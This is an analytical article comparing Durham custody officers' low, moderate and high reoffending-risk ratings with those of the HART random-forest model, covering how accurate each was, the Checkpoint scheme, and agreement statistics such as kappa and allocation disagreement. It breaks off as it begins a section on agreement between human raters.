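# Agreement between officers and statistical models in risk classification

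## Risk categories, statistical tools and the people who use them

Police officers, detention staff and judges often have to estimate what a person will do, such as whether a suspect will offend again or a defendant will return to court. Many record the estimate as a category, usually low, moderate or high risk. In some places, a statistical model also sorts the same suspects and defendants into categories, using facts already on file. The two ratings often differ, and researchers have used the pattern of agreement to evaluate the models, the staff, and how the staff use the models.

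In England and Wales, custody officers make one such estimate after an arrest, when they decide whether to bail the suspect, hold him, send the case for prosecution or divert it to a programme outside the courts. Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist, describes a typical case in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. Police have caught a man with drugs at three o'clock on a Saturday morning. He has no weapon and no record of violent or serious crime. The officer can release him on bail in the morning or keep him for two days to make sure he reaches court on Monday.

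In the autumn of 2016, custody officers in Durham, in north-east England, answered two yes-or-no questions about each suspect on a computer form. The first was whether the suspect would be arrested again in the Durham force area, for a new offence, within two years. The second was whether any of the new offences would be serious, such as murder, grievous bodily harm, robbery, a sexual offence or a firearms offence. Two noes meant a forecast of low risk, a yes and a no meant moderate risk, and two yeses meant high risk. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), a model that Barnes had developed with the force, also classified each suspect as low, moderate or high risk, but the officers did not see its result. Urwin (2016), who was the force's head of criminal justice, reported the exercise in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*.

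Suppose the officer answers yes to the first question and no to the second for the man with the drugs, which makes the man moderate risk, while the model rates him low risk. The mismatch does not show which rating is right. Interpreting it requires knowing what the model does, what the category means in each rating, and whether either rating could have influenced the other.

### What goes into a risk tool and what comes out

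A risk tool is a statistical model that turns recorded facts about a person into a score or a risk category. Most tools in use are fairly simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools in the courts, found that few of them use machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, has nine factors, each with a whole-number weight that makes the score easy to work out. HART is more complex. It uses 34 facts, most of them about the suspect's offending history, but also age, gender and postcode. Each of its 509 decision trees produces one vote for low, moderate or high risk, and the category with the most votes becomes the forecast. The trees were built from about 104,000 earlier custody events whose outcomes the force already knew.

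A risk category does not show how close the vote was. Urwin examined nine suspects from 2013 in detail. One was rated low risk with 198 votes, against 196 for moderate and 115 for high. Police later arrested this suspect for arson with intent to endanger life and for grievous bodily harm. Another was rated high risk with 248 votes, against 242 for moderate, and was not arrested again in the next two years.

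The first of those suspects went to court and was found not guilty, yet the study counts the case as a serious offence that the model failed to predict. This follows from the choice of outcome, which someone has to make before building a model. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) lists the options that designers of these tools have chosen: arrest, conviction or imprisonment; felonies only or lesser offences too; and a period of two, three or five years. Each option is defensible, and the same person can receive different scores depending on which ones the designers choose.

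The choice of outcome also determines the base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs. Of the 14,882 custody events in Durham in 2013, 11.9 per cent preceded a serious offence within two years, 48.4 per cent preceded only less serious offending, and 39.8 per cent preceded none. A longer window would have raised the first figure. Greene and colleagues cite a study of violent reoffending in which the base rate was 15 per cent over three and a half years, 31 per cent over six and 43 per cent over ten.

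Where the base rate is very low, even someone labelled "high" risk can have a small chance of the predicted outcome. In one American pretrial data set that Greene and colleagues discuss, 3.8 per cent of people were arrested for a violent crime. A defendant with three times that risk would stand out from the rest but would still have a nearly 89 per cent chance of not being arrested for one.

### Cutting a probability into categories

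Many risk tools produce a probability, and somebody has to decide which probabilities count as low, moderate or high. A tool might give a suspect a 35 per cent chance of a new arrest within two years. If one police force treats anything below 20 per cent as low, anything from 20 up to 50 as moderate, and 50 or more as high, it will classify the suspect as moderate. If a neighbouring force uses the same tool but starts its moderate category at 10 per cent and its high category at 30, it will classify the same suspect as high. An officer who also put the chance at 35 per cent, and who shared the first force's idea of "high", would agree with the tool's classification at the first force and disagree with it at the second.

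Where the line should go depends on how bad one thinks each kind of mistake is. Suppose that failing to flag a person who reoffends (a miss) is *k* times as bad as flagging one who does not (a false alarm); *k* is the cost ratio. If the person's chance of reoffending is *p*, then leaving them out of the high category has an expected cost of *k* × *p*, and putting them in it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Putting them in has the lower expected cost when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). The line therefore falls at 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad, at 33 per cent if a miss is twice as bad, and at 20 per cent if it is four times as bad. Someone who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm would class the suspect at 35 per cent as high risk, while someone who thinks them equally bad would not. Data on reoffending cannot settle which of these people is right, and Dyevre and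 Shahvaroughi accordingly call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

HART applies the cost ratio earlier, while the model is being built, and this shifts the votes. Durham Constabulary most wanted to avoid a low forecast for someone who then committed a serious offence, so it accepted more false alarms. When Urwin ran the model on the 2013 records, it classed 18.5 per cent of custody events as high risk, although only 11.9 per cent of all events led to a serious offence.

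Money and staffing also affect how people are classified. Greene and colleagues report that agencies often adjust a tool's output afterwards until the spread of categories looks about right to them, because a tool that rates 90 per cent of people on probation as high risk does not help them decide whom to supervise most closely. A person's category may then depend partly on how many supervisors there are.

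Statistical tools can also disagree with each other. In *State v. Gordon*, an Iowa case, the defendant's pre-sentence report put him at high risk of sexual reoffending on a tool with three categories, while another tool, with five, rated him as average. A disagreement between an officer and a tool therefore does not prove that the officer judged badly.

### What the word "risk" refers to

Police risk assessment considers how likely an event is, how often it may happen, whom it may affect and how much harm it would do. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) takes that description from the national College of Policing. A single word such as "moderate" has to summarise all four factors, and two raters can weigh them differently.

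A person's chance of committing any new offence can be very different from their chance of committing a serious one. A persistent shoplifter, for example, may be almost certain to steal again but very unlikely to hurt anybody. A tool that forecasts any kind of reoffending would put him in its top category. HART would most likely classify him as moderate risk, because its moderate category means a new offence that is not serious, however probable that offence is. The two questions Durham's officers answered used the same definitions, which removes one source of confusion from the comparison. Officers elsewhere who simply tick "low", "medium" or "high" don't have these definitions to guide them.

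"Risk" can also mean the response that somebody thinks is necessary. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that a moderate forecast in Durham was to make a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution. Category and response are linked even more closely in domestic abuse cases. British police use a checklist known as DASH to structure an officer's conversation with the victim, and Kent and colleagues point out that the resulting grade decides who gets help. High-risk victims are referred to a conference of several agencies, while those graded standard or medium typically receive little or no specialist follow-up. An officer who believes that a victim needs protection tonight therefore has a reason to write "high" whatever the odds of another assault. That grade would look like a poor forecast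 when compared with a model's probability, although the officer may not have intended it as a forecast.

Decisions differ even more from forecasts. A judge may send someone to prison for deterrence or because the crime deserves it, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn against treating the sentence as if it revealed the judge's private estimate of reoffending. The agreement rate, the share of cases that the person and the tool place in the same category, is easiest to interpret when both estimate the same thing about the same outcome.

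### Hidden scores and scores on the screen

In a blind comparison, the person rates the case without seeing the tool's output. Durham's exercise was blind, and Urwin withheld the forecasts so that officers could not try to match them. The agreement rate from a blind comparison shows how often the two judgements coincide. Some of that agreement will be due to chance, particularly if both raters favour the same category, and researchers use a statistic called kappa to allow for it. Agreement is also not independent confirmation, because the officer and the model both rely on the suspect's criminal record, and a misleading record can lead both to the same wrong answer.

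When officers can see the model's score, the agreement rate includes both ratings they would have made anyway and ratings they changed because of the score. Suppose their ratings match the displayed score in 80 cases out of 100. They might have made the same 80 ratings unaided, or they might have matched in only 55 and changed their minds in the other 25 when they saw the score. The final records would be identical. The difference is reliance, the extent to which seeing the output changes a person's decision, and measuring it requires knowing what people decide without the score. In one laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases when they received the algorithm's advice.

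An override is a decision that departs from a tool's output after the person has seen it. A Durham officer who answers "moderate" while the hidden forecast is "high" disagrees with the model but does not override it. Override rates are ambiguous in the same way as agreement rates. A low override rate may mean that staff defer to the tool, or that they would have reached the same view anyway. Urwin, writing before any Durham officer had seen a forecast, thought that officers might use the score when it confirmed what they already believed and disregard it when it did not. In that case the records would show plenty of agreement even though the tool had not changed any decisions.

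### Two readings of a disagreement

When a person and a tool disagree, the person may have information that the tool lacks, or may be applying a different standard or making a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for the recorded facts, and the human prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). Here *U* stands for relevant facts that are not entered into the tool, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* is noise, such as the effect of a suspect's manner or the judge's tiredness. The functions *f* and *g* may also weigh the same facts differently. In this notation, the person's extra information is *U*, and mistakes can come from *ε* or *g*. A difference of standard can arise even when the two predictions are equal, if the person and the tool use different cut points.

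The first reading deserves to be taken seriously in Durham because HART used only the force's own data. For five of the nine suspects Urwin examined, the Police National Computer held warning markers, such as for violence or mental health, that the model lacked, and for two it held more criminal history. She could not tell whether any of this would have changed the forecasts. Oswald and colleagues, who include Urwin and Barnes, go further and expect that custody officers will "frequently" know of information that should override the model.

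Research comparing human and statistical prediction in general is less favourable to the officers. Urwin cites a review of 136 studies from many fields in which human judgement beat the statistical method in only eight, generally because the humans had more data. Kent and colleagues cite a newer review of 31 studies in criminal justice and related settings, which also tended to favour the tools over unstructured judgement. Extra information can help, but people who depart from a formula do not usually improve on it.

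A different standard is harder to detect than a mistake. An officer might agree entirely with HART's estimate of a suspect's risk and still say "moderate" where the model's output is "high", because the officer is less willing than the force to accept false alarms. Following up the suspects can show whether a forecast came true, but not that the officer weighed the two kinds of error wrongly.

Following up suspects is the natural way to test whether officers depart from the model because of knowledge or error. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reported preliminary results for people who came into Durham custody in 2016 and 2017. Over two years, HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time and the officers 52.2 per cent. When officer and model choose the same category, they are both right or both wrong, so if the two figures cover the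 same cases, the gap of 1.6 percentage points comes entirely from cases where they differed. The model was right in only slightly more of those cases than the officers, so the officers' departures are very unlikely to have been mere error. They may not have reflected special knowledge either, because an officer who called every suspect moderate would have been right 48 per cent of the time on the 2013 figures.

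## The Durham comparison of custody officers with a model

Before any custody officer in Durham saw a HART forecast, Urwin tested the model on old cases and then compared its forecasts with the officers' own. On the old cases, HART was right a little over six times in ten, and it overrated risk more often than it underrated it.

### How HART produces a forecast

HART is a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a case into one of the three categories using a series of questions about recorded facts, such as the suspect's age or the time since his last arrest. Each of HART's 509 trees was trained on a random selection of the custody events of 2008 to 2012 and a random selection of the 34 predictors. The trees therefore differ, and a quirk in one has little effect on the combined result.

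The trees' votes produce a separate forecast for each custody event, so someone arrested three times in a year gets three forecasts. These may differ, because by the third arrest he is older, has a longer record and may have moved house.

A random forest can use relationships that do not follow a straight line, such as the one between past drug offences and forecast risk. In the 2013 records, suspects with a low forecast had almost no past drug offences, those with a moderate forecast averaged 1.2, and those with a high forecast averaged 0.83. Urwin suggests that people with addictions may offend often but seldom seriously. A formula that added points for each drug offence would push such people towards the high category.

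The forecast groups differed most in whether suspects had a criminal record. Suspects with a low forecast averaged 0.57 earlier offences, against 20 for those with a moderate forecast and 32 for those with a high one. The high group was also younger, with an average age of 25 compared with 34 in the low group. Police held an average of 71 intelligence reports per suspect in the high group and fewer than two in the low group. HART uses the number of these reports but not their reliability.

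The use of postcodes drew criticism. The campaign group Fair Trials reports in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* that the force also fed the model postcode profiles bought from the data company Experian, with labels such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope". A 2017 study of HART that Fair Trials quotes warned of a feedback loop. If police concentrate on the postcodes with the most high forecasts, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests will become outcomes in the next version of the model. Outsiders would have struggled to check for such effects by reading the model itself, which had more than 4.2 million decision points according to Oswald and colleagues.

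### The errors the force preferred

Urwin calls an error "dangerous" when the suspect does something worse than forecast, and "cautious" when he does something less serious or nothing at all. The force had set HART's cost ratios to avoid low forecasts for future serious offenders, so cautious errors were more common. In the data Barnes used to build the model, there were 1.94 cautious errors for every dangerous one. For serious offences alone, there were 2.8 false alarms for every miss.

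Those figures come from a test done as part of building the model. Each tree classifies cases left out of its own training data, which gave HART an estimated accuracy of 68.5 per cent. The test is lenient because those cases come from the same years as the training data and were used to train other trees. Urwin's own test used all 14,882 custody events of 2013, none of which had gone into the model. For each event, she generated the forecast HART would have given at the time and checked it against the suspect's offending over the next two years. HART's accuracy in this test was lower, at 62.8 per cent.

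**HART's forecasts for 2013 custody events (per cent)**

| Category | Share of forecasts | Share of actual outcomes | Forecasts that proved right | Actual outcomes forecast correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.5 | 11.9 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | 51.0 | 48.4 | 63.8 | 67.3 |
| Low | 30.6 | 39.8 | 78.6 | 60.4 |

Some loss of accuracy on new data is normal. Urwin cites a similar model for people on probation in the United States, which Barnes had helped to test, whose accuracy fell by 8.3 points. Crime in Durham was also changing, with violence and sexual offences making up a growing share of recorded crime during the follow-up. But the loss was heaviest in the category that mattered most to the force. HART correctly classified 72.6 per cent of future serious offenders in the construction data, but only 52.8 per cent in 2013.

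Urwin found it reassuring that the ratio of cautious to dangerous errors had risen to 2.26, and she concluded that the model had become more cautious in response to a different group of suspects. In her figures for serious offences alone, however, the number of false alarms per miss fell from 2.8 to 2.2. Suspects who received a moderate forecast and then committed a serious offence rose from 2.25 per cent of all cases in the construction data to 4.88 per cent in 2013. HART's trees were the same in both tests, so the model had not adapted. It was classifying different suspects, and it missed more of the serious offenders among them.

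The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that low forecasts were accurate 98 per cent of the time and high forecasts 88 per cent. Both numbers match figures in Urwin's study, but they overstate how many forecasts proved right. About 98 per cent of the suspects with a low forecast in 2013 committed no serious offence (2.4 per cent did), but 19 per cent committed a lesser offence, so their low forecasts were wrong too. The 88 per cent is the share of suspects with a high forecast who committed any new offence, and only 34 per cent committed a serious one.

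Among all suspects in 2013, 88 per cent committed no serious offence in the next two years, compared with 98 per cent of those with a low forecast. That difference of about ten percentage points is useful to an officer deciding whom to release, but it is smaller than "98 per cent accurate" implies.

None of this could show whether HART was better than the officers already making the decisions. Motherboard pointed out that there were no baseline figures for the accuracy of officers' judgements, and Durham had only begun to collect them.

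### 888 custody events, two forecasts each

The blind comparison ran from 20 September to 9 November 2016. Urwin's final sample contained 888 custody events with usable forecasts from both the officer and HART.

Urwin, not the officers, assigned the category "moderate", based on a yes to the question about any new arrest and a no to the one about a serious offence. An officer who gave these answers was making quite a definite prediction that police in Durham would arrest the person again within two years, but not for anything as serious as robbery or grievous bodily harm. Officers could not answer "unsure", so even those with no idea what a suspect would do had to choose yes or no, and the category does not distinguish a confident yes from a hesitant one.

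Officers completed the questions in about 80 per cent of the cases where they could have. Urwin mentions problems with the computer form and some reluctance to add to an already long list of tasks. She also recognises that officers may have skipped certain kinds of suspect, or avoided making forecasts in a category they were uncomfortable with. If officers tended to skip the people they found most worrying, for example, the sample would contain too few high ratings. The sample has no juveniles because of other research under way in the force, although HART could produce forecasts for them.

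**Officers' and HART's forecasts for the same 888 custody events**

| | Officer: high | Officer: moderate | Officer: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HART: high** | 1.58% (14) | 11.49% (102) | 2.03% (18) | 15.09% (134) |
| **HART: moderate** | 3.49% (31) | 39.86% (354) | 13.29% (118) | 56.64% (503) |
| **HART: low** | 1.35% (12) | 12.16% (108) | 14.75% (131) | 28.27% (251) |
| **Total** | 6.42% (57) | 63.51% (564) | 30.07% (267) | 100% (888) |

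The percentages are Urwin's, and the counts in brackets are calculated from them. Officer and model chose the same category in 499 events (the sum of the three cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right), an agreement rate of 56.19 per cent before adjusting for chance. Officers rated 63.5 per cent of suspects moderate and 6.4 per cent high, while HART rated 56.6 per cent moderate and 15.1 per cent high.

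HART's cost ratios explain part of the difference in high ratings. Officers were asked only what they thought would happen, with no such weighting. Even if an officer and HART had agreed on every suspect's odds, HART would have issued more high forecasts.

Oswald and colleagues, who include Urwin and Barnes, give slightly different figures. They report an agreement rate of 55.5 per cent and say that 61.4 per cent of officers' predictions were moderate. They call these early results, and the draft of their paper dates from August 2017, eight months after Urwin completed her study. The two sets of figures may not cover the same custody events, so they are best treated separately.

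The same paper describes officers as "generally uneasy with forecasting at either extreme". Urwin had similarly suggested that officers choose moderate to avoid a serious mistake in either direction. Both are interpretations, because a count of ratings cannot show what the officers felt. The ratings in the table fit this explanation better for the high category, which officers used less than half as often as HART did, than for the low category, which they used slightly more often (30.1 per cent against 28.3). Urwin left open whether agreement was high on moderate cases because officers understood those suspects better or because they preferred the category.

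### Following the suspects for two years

Urwin did not try to establish whether the officers or the model were more accurate, because the suspects' two-year follow-up period had barely begun. Barnes made that comparison for people who entered custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time and the officers 52.2 per cent, as described in the previous section.

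HART's accuracy in the comparison was nine percentage points lower than on the 2013 cases, possibly in part because its training data was old. If the force was still using the original version, the newest training cases were almost four years old when the comparison started. The University of Cambridge article on HART quotes Barnes as saying that such a model needs to be refreshed often, because it may not adjust at once to a change in priorities, as an officer can.

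Picking one of the three risk categories at random would be right one time in three, so Fair Trials was wrong to dismiss 53.8 per cent accuracy as no better than flipping a coin. Calling everybody moderate is a harder standard to beat. If outcomes in the later period were similar to those of 2013, that would be right 48 per cent of the time, and HART and the officers did only a few points better.

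Overall accuracy also favours the officers over HART, because it counts a false alarm and a missed serious offence as equally bad, and the force did not. HART could be less accurate overall than the officers and still do what Durham wanted. A fair test would count each kind of error separately for both the officers and the model, then apply the force's weights.

Thompson gives figures of 89.8 per cent for HART and 81.2 per cent for officers, in a sentence about people who returned to custody for a serious offence and who "had been at high risk". Read literally, the sentence means that officers had rated 81.2 per cent of these people high risk. That is very hard to reconcile with the officers' ratings in autumn 2016, when they rated only 6.4 per cent of suspects high risk. If about 12 per cent of suspects went on to commit a serious offence, as in 2013, the officers could have identified at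 most 54 per cent of them, even if every high rating was correct.

The numbers would make more sense as the share of serious reoffenders whom the officer or model had rated moderate or high. For HART that share was 94 per cent in 2013. They could also be the share of high ratings that were followed by a new arrest of any kind, which is how the BBC's 88 per cent arose. HART does better than the officers on both readings. Neither reading means that officers or HART had identified more than 80 per cent of the dangerous suspects in advance.

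The figures for low ratings are easier to interpret. Thompson reports that HART was right about 78.8 per cent of the people it rated low, against 66.5 per cent for officers. HART's figure was almost the same in 2013, at 78.6 per cent. Its twelve-point lead over officers is surprising because it led by only 1.6 points overall, and this suggests that officers' moderate and high ratings were right at least as often as HART's. If both used each category as often as they had in autumn 2016, HART was right in about 44 per cent of its moderate and high ratings combined, and officers in about 46 per cent. HART's many precautionary high forecasts, most of which had proved wrong in 2013, would help to explain its lower figure.

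Barnes thought experienced officers did "quite well" at anticipating who would be arrested again, but that HART did "noticeably better". He also valued the model's consistency, because each officer develops different rules over a career while the model applies the same ones to everybody. HART will always give the same forecast for the same record, but measuring how much officers differ from one another would require several officers to rate the same suspect.

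All of these results reached the public through the press. *AI can predict reoffending, university study finds* (Walker, 2022) appeared on the same day as Thompson's article and has nearly the same text, except that the force describes how "we" can support "our officers". Both articles probably reproduce a press release, so they count as one source. Barnes's results were preliminary, and his final report still had no publication date in January 2022.

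Some of the officers' predictions in this later group may also not have been blind. During the trial, Urwin told the BBC that HART was not affecting custody sergeants' decisions and that the force would probably put it into live use within two or three months. If it went live before October 2017, some officers may have seen its forecast before making their own, which would bring the two accuracy figures closer together.

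### Checkpoint and the end of HART

HART's main practical purpose was to find people with a moderate forecast who could join Checkpoint, which the Law Gazette describes as a deferred prosecution scheme. Suspects with a high forecast were not eligible. The programme tried to deal with the causes of offending, and suspects who completed it avoided prosecution.

Limiting the scheme to moderate forecasts also made it easier to test. Durham was running a randomised trial, which assigned eligible suspects by chance to either Checkpoint or the normal process. *Forecasting General Offending in Durham*, a set of slides about HART, explains that researchers usually choose participants for such trials by excluding suspects with violent offences, several previous arrests and so on, which leaves people who are unlikely to offend much anyway. The programme then has little offending to prevent, so even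 a real benefit is hard to detect. In the simulation on the slides, Checkpoint cut offending by just under 30 per cent with either selection method. The simulated trial detected that benefit only 30 per cent of the time with the usual rules, and practically every time with HART's forecasts.

Checkpoint was meant to help moderate-risk people, and a cautious error would have shut some of them out by forecasting high risk. Of the suspects whom HART would have rated high in 2013, 54 per cent went on to commit only lesser offences, which made them moderate risk by the model's own definition. There were about 1,490 such custody events that year, although other eligibility rules would have excluded some of them.

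The officers' forecasts do not appear to have determined who was eligible. The trial rules on the slides exclude suspects whom the model rates low or high risk, and they do not mention the officer's rating. Officers could still influence who took part, because a custody sergeant had to refer each suspect. The slides show sergeants referring 5 per cent of the suspects they consider high risk, 30 per cent of those they consider moderate and 10 per cent of those they consider low. Sergeants would hold back low-risk suspects for fear that random assignment would lead to their prosecution. These round numbers look like assumptions for the simulation, so they are weak evidence of what sergeants did.

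The referral process may also have affected the agreement table. An officer who knew that Checkpoint was for moderate-risk suspects, and who believed that his own answers counted, would have had a reason to answer "yes" and then "no" for anyone he wanted to divert. An officer who learned that a suspect was eligible could also have guessed the hidden forecast. It is unclear how the force kept the forecast from officers while using it to select people for the trial.

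Fair Trials later obtained the force's totals through a freedom of information request. Between 2016 and 2021, HART made 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people. The category counts are 12,262 moderate, 7,111 low and 3,292 high, which add up to 400 more than the stated total. By these counts, about 54 per cent of forecasts were moderate and 15 per cent high, close to the model's shares in the blind comparison.

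Thompson says HART ended in September 2020, a year earlier than the period in the Fair Trials figures suggests. The force said it could no longer justify the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal requirements. According to Fair Trials, the force has not released figures on how many people went to Checkpoint, or how many it charged, after a HART assessment.

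## How to measure agreement, and where disagreement falls

Durham's officers and HART put the suspect in the same category in 499 of 888 custody events, or 56.2 per cent. Most of that agreement would be expected even if their ratings were unrelated, because both rated most suspects moderate. The chance-corrected figures that follow are calculated from the table Urwin published; she did not report them herself.

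### Agreement beyond chance

The agreement rate is *A*. Chance agreement, *C*, is the rate expected if the officers' 888 ratings were shuffled and dealt out at random, one to each suspect. Moderate ratings would still make up 63.5 per cent of the total, but each suspect's shuffled rating would be unrelated to his case. HART rated 56.6 per cent of suspects moderate, so 0.566 × 0.635, or 36.0 per cent, would be rated moderate by both. The same multiplication gives 8.5 per cent for low and 1.0 per cent for high. Adding the three products before rounding them gives a *C* of 45.4 per cent.

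Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*) = (0.562 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454) = 0.20

A kappa of 1 means that the two raters always match, and 0 means that they match only as often as the shuffled cards would. In Durham, shuffling would produce about 404 matches on average. The officers and HART had 95 more matches than that, out of a possible 484, which gives a kappa of about 0.20. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true kappa could be anywhere between about 0.14 and 0.26, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same officers rated many of the suspects.

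Researchers often describe a kappa value with a word. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, values up to 0.20 are "slight" and those from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", so Durham's result is on the border between the two. These words carry little information. *Not All the Same* (2024), a study of similarity judgements in video games, calls the choice of any such scale "inevitably arbitrary".

### How the category totals affect kappa

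HART rated 134 suspects high and the officers rated 57 high. Even if HART's 134 had included all 57 of the officers', the two would still have differed on the other 77 that HART rated high. With these totals, they could have agreed on at most 811 events, which would give a kappa of 0.84.

Cohen recommended dividing kappa by this maximum when describing how strong the agreement is. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), a comparison of agreement statistics, reports that researchers have largely forgotten this advice. The division raises Durham's figure from 0.20 to 0.23. But Cohen also wrote, in a passage quoted in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (2020), that disagreement forced by different totals has the same bad consequences as any other. This is true for a suspect, who has two conflicting ratings whatever the reason. The adjusted figure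 is more useful for judging whether officers and HART would pick out the same people if officers used each category as often as HART did.

Kappa also falls when one category dominates. Suppose an officer and a model agree on 85 per cent of suspects, and each rates half the suspects low and half moderate. Chance agreement is 50 per cent, and kappa is 0.70. If they still agree on 85 per cent but each rates 90 per cent moderate and 10 per cent low, chance agreement rises to 82 per cent and kappa drops to 0.17. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports this problem, which it calls the "kappa paradox", in a study where two people scored summaries of court judgments and gave almost everything a 4 or a 5.

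Some statisticians treat this as a defect in kappa. A low kappa can also be a fair description of the data, because two raters who call nearly everyone moderate have given little evidence that they can tell suspects apart. Kappas from two police forces are not directly comparable if the forces use the categories in different proportions.

### Giving credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa treats a mismatch between moderate and high the same as one between low and high. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close. With three categories, linear weights give half credit to neighbouring categories and quadratic weights give three-quarters, while a low–high mismatch earns nothing. The partial credits count towards both *A* and *C*, and the formula stays the same.

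With linear weights, Durham's agreement is 76.4 per cent, compared with 69.5 per cent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.23. With quadratic weights, agreement is 86.5 per cent, compared with 81.6 per cent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.27. Both kappas are higher than the unweighted 0.20 because the officers' and HART's ratings were seldom at opposite ends of the scale. This happened in 30 events, compared with about 56 expected by chance.

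The choice of weights can matter much more than this. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters placed seven items on a four-point scale, and the same ratings gave a kappa of 0.53 unweighted, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. The raters had committed to quadratic weights before comparing their ratings, so they could not pick whichever result looked best. With so few items, changing a single rating would have moved the quadratic kappa by about 0.13.

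Both sets of weights assume that the categories are evenly spaced, which is hard to defend in Durham. The step from low to moderate is the difference between no new offence and, say, a shoplifting arrest, while the step from moderate to high could be the difference between shoplifting and murder. The weights are also symmetrical, so the 18 events that HART rated high and the officer low count the same as the 12 that HART rated low and the officer high. The force, however, was far more worried about rating a dangerous person low. A force could choose weights that matched its priorities, but the kappa would then depend on those priorities too.

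### Disagreement about how many and about whom

The officers and HART disagreed in 389 events, or 43.8 per cent. *Not All the Same* recommends two measures as easier to interpret than kappa, and together they add up to this figure. Quantity disagreement is the part that results from the two raters using the categories in different proportions. Allocation disagreement is the rest, where they put different people into the categories.

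Quantity disagreement is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two raters' totals in each category. HART had 77 more high ratings than the officers, who had 61 more moderate ratings and 16 more low ones. Half of 77 + 61 + 16 is 77 events, or 8.7 per cent of the sample. The other 312 events on which they disagreed, or 35.1 per cent of the sample, are allocation disagreement.

| | Events | Share of all events | Share of disagreements |
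|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity disagreement | 77 | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Allocation disagreement | 312 | 35.1% | 80.2% |
| All disagreement | 389 | 43.8% | 100% |

The events with one low and one moderate rating illustrate allocation disagreement. HART gave a moderate rating to 118 suspects whom the officers rated low, and a low rating to 108 whom the officers rated moderate. These differences nearly cancel out in the totals, which is why HART and the officers gave similar numbers of low ratings, though often to different suspects.

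Different use of the categories therefore accounts for about a fifth of the disagreements. The officers gave 61 more moderate ratings than HART did, which is 6.9 per cent of the sample and about a sixth of the disagreements. Training the officers to use moderate exactly as often as HART would have left most of the disagreements in place. It might not have removed even those 61, because officers who gave more high ratings might have given them to suspects HART did not rate high.

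This calculation only detects a preference for moderate ratings that HART did not share. In 2013, 48.4 per cent of custody events had a moderate outcome. If the figure was similar in 2016, both the officers (63.5 per cent) and HART (56.6 per cent) rated too many suspects moderate. A shared skew towards moderate produces agreement, so it does not appear in either kind of disagreement.

### The most agreement and the most disagreement

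When HART rated a suspect moderate, the officer agreed 70 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for low and 10 per cent for high. But in 359 of the 389 disagreements, or 92 per cent, either the officer or HART had rated the suspect moderate.

Both facts follow largely from the size and position of the moderate category. The officer, HART or both chose moderate in 713 of the 888 events. Moderate also borders both of the other categories, so a disagreement excludes it only when one rating is low and the other high. If the officers' ratings had been assigned at random, about 88 per cent of the disagreements would have had moderate on one side, and the actual figure of 92 per cent is only slightly higher.

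Calculating kappa for one category at a time removes most of the effect of size. The kappa for low, for instance, treats moderate and high as a single "not low" category and measures only how well the officer and HART agree on which suspects are low.

| Category | Both chose it | Expected by chance | Officers' use of it overall | Officers' use of it when HART chose it | Kappa against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
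| High | 14 | 8.6 | 6.4% | 10.4% | 0.06 |
| Moderate | 354 | 319.5 | 63.5% | 70.4% | 0.16 |
| Low | 131 | 75.5 | 30.1% | 52.2% | 0.30 |

Officers rated 63.5 per cent of all suspects moderate, and 70.4 per cent of those HART rated moderate, a difference of only seven percentage points. For low ratings, the same comparison gives a difference of 22 points.

Officers and HART agreed only about half of the time on low-risk suspects, which concerned Urwin because a wrong low rating can be the most dangerous error. Her concern is reasonable, but after adjusting for chance, officers and HART still agreed more on the low-risk category than on any other. Urwin also raised the possibility that officers understood moderate-risk suspects better. The kappa of 0.16 for that category is evidence against this, at least if HART's forecasts are the standard.

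The kappa for the high-risk category needs more caution. The officer and HART agreed on whether a suspect was high risk in 82 per cent of events, but in nearly all of those they agreed that he was not. Because the category was so rare, and HART used it more than twice as often as the officers did, kappa could not have exceeded 0.56. Dividing each category's kappa by its maximum gives 0.11 for high, 0.19 for moderate and 0.32 for low, which is the same order as before the adjustment.

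The two questions on the officers' form help explain the pattern. The kappa of 0.30 for low also measures agreement between officers and HART on the first question, whether the suspect would be arrested again. The 0.06 for high measures their agreement on the second, whether he would do something serious. The form had no separate question for moderate, so when officers and HART differed on either question, one of them had usually rated the suspect moderate.

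*Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) describes how the linear-weighted kappa is a weighted average of the kappas obtained by cutting the scale in two at each possible point. Durham's 0.23 is the average of 0.30 for the cut between low and moderate and 0.06 for the cut between moderate and high, with the first counting about twice as much. The single figure does not show that officers and HART agreed somewhat on who would offend again but hardly at all on who was dangerous.

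### How closely human raters agree

A kappa of 0.20 would be less surprising if two officers rating the same suspect also disagreed often. Nobody appears to have tested that in Durham, but researchers have compared human raters in other settings.

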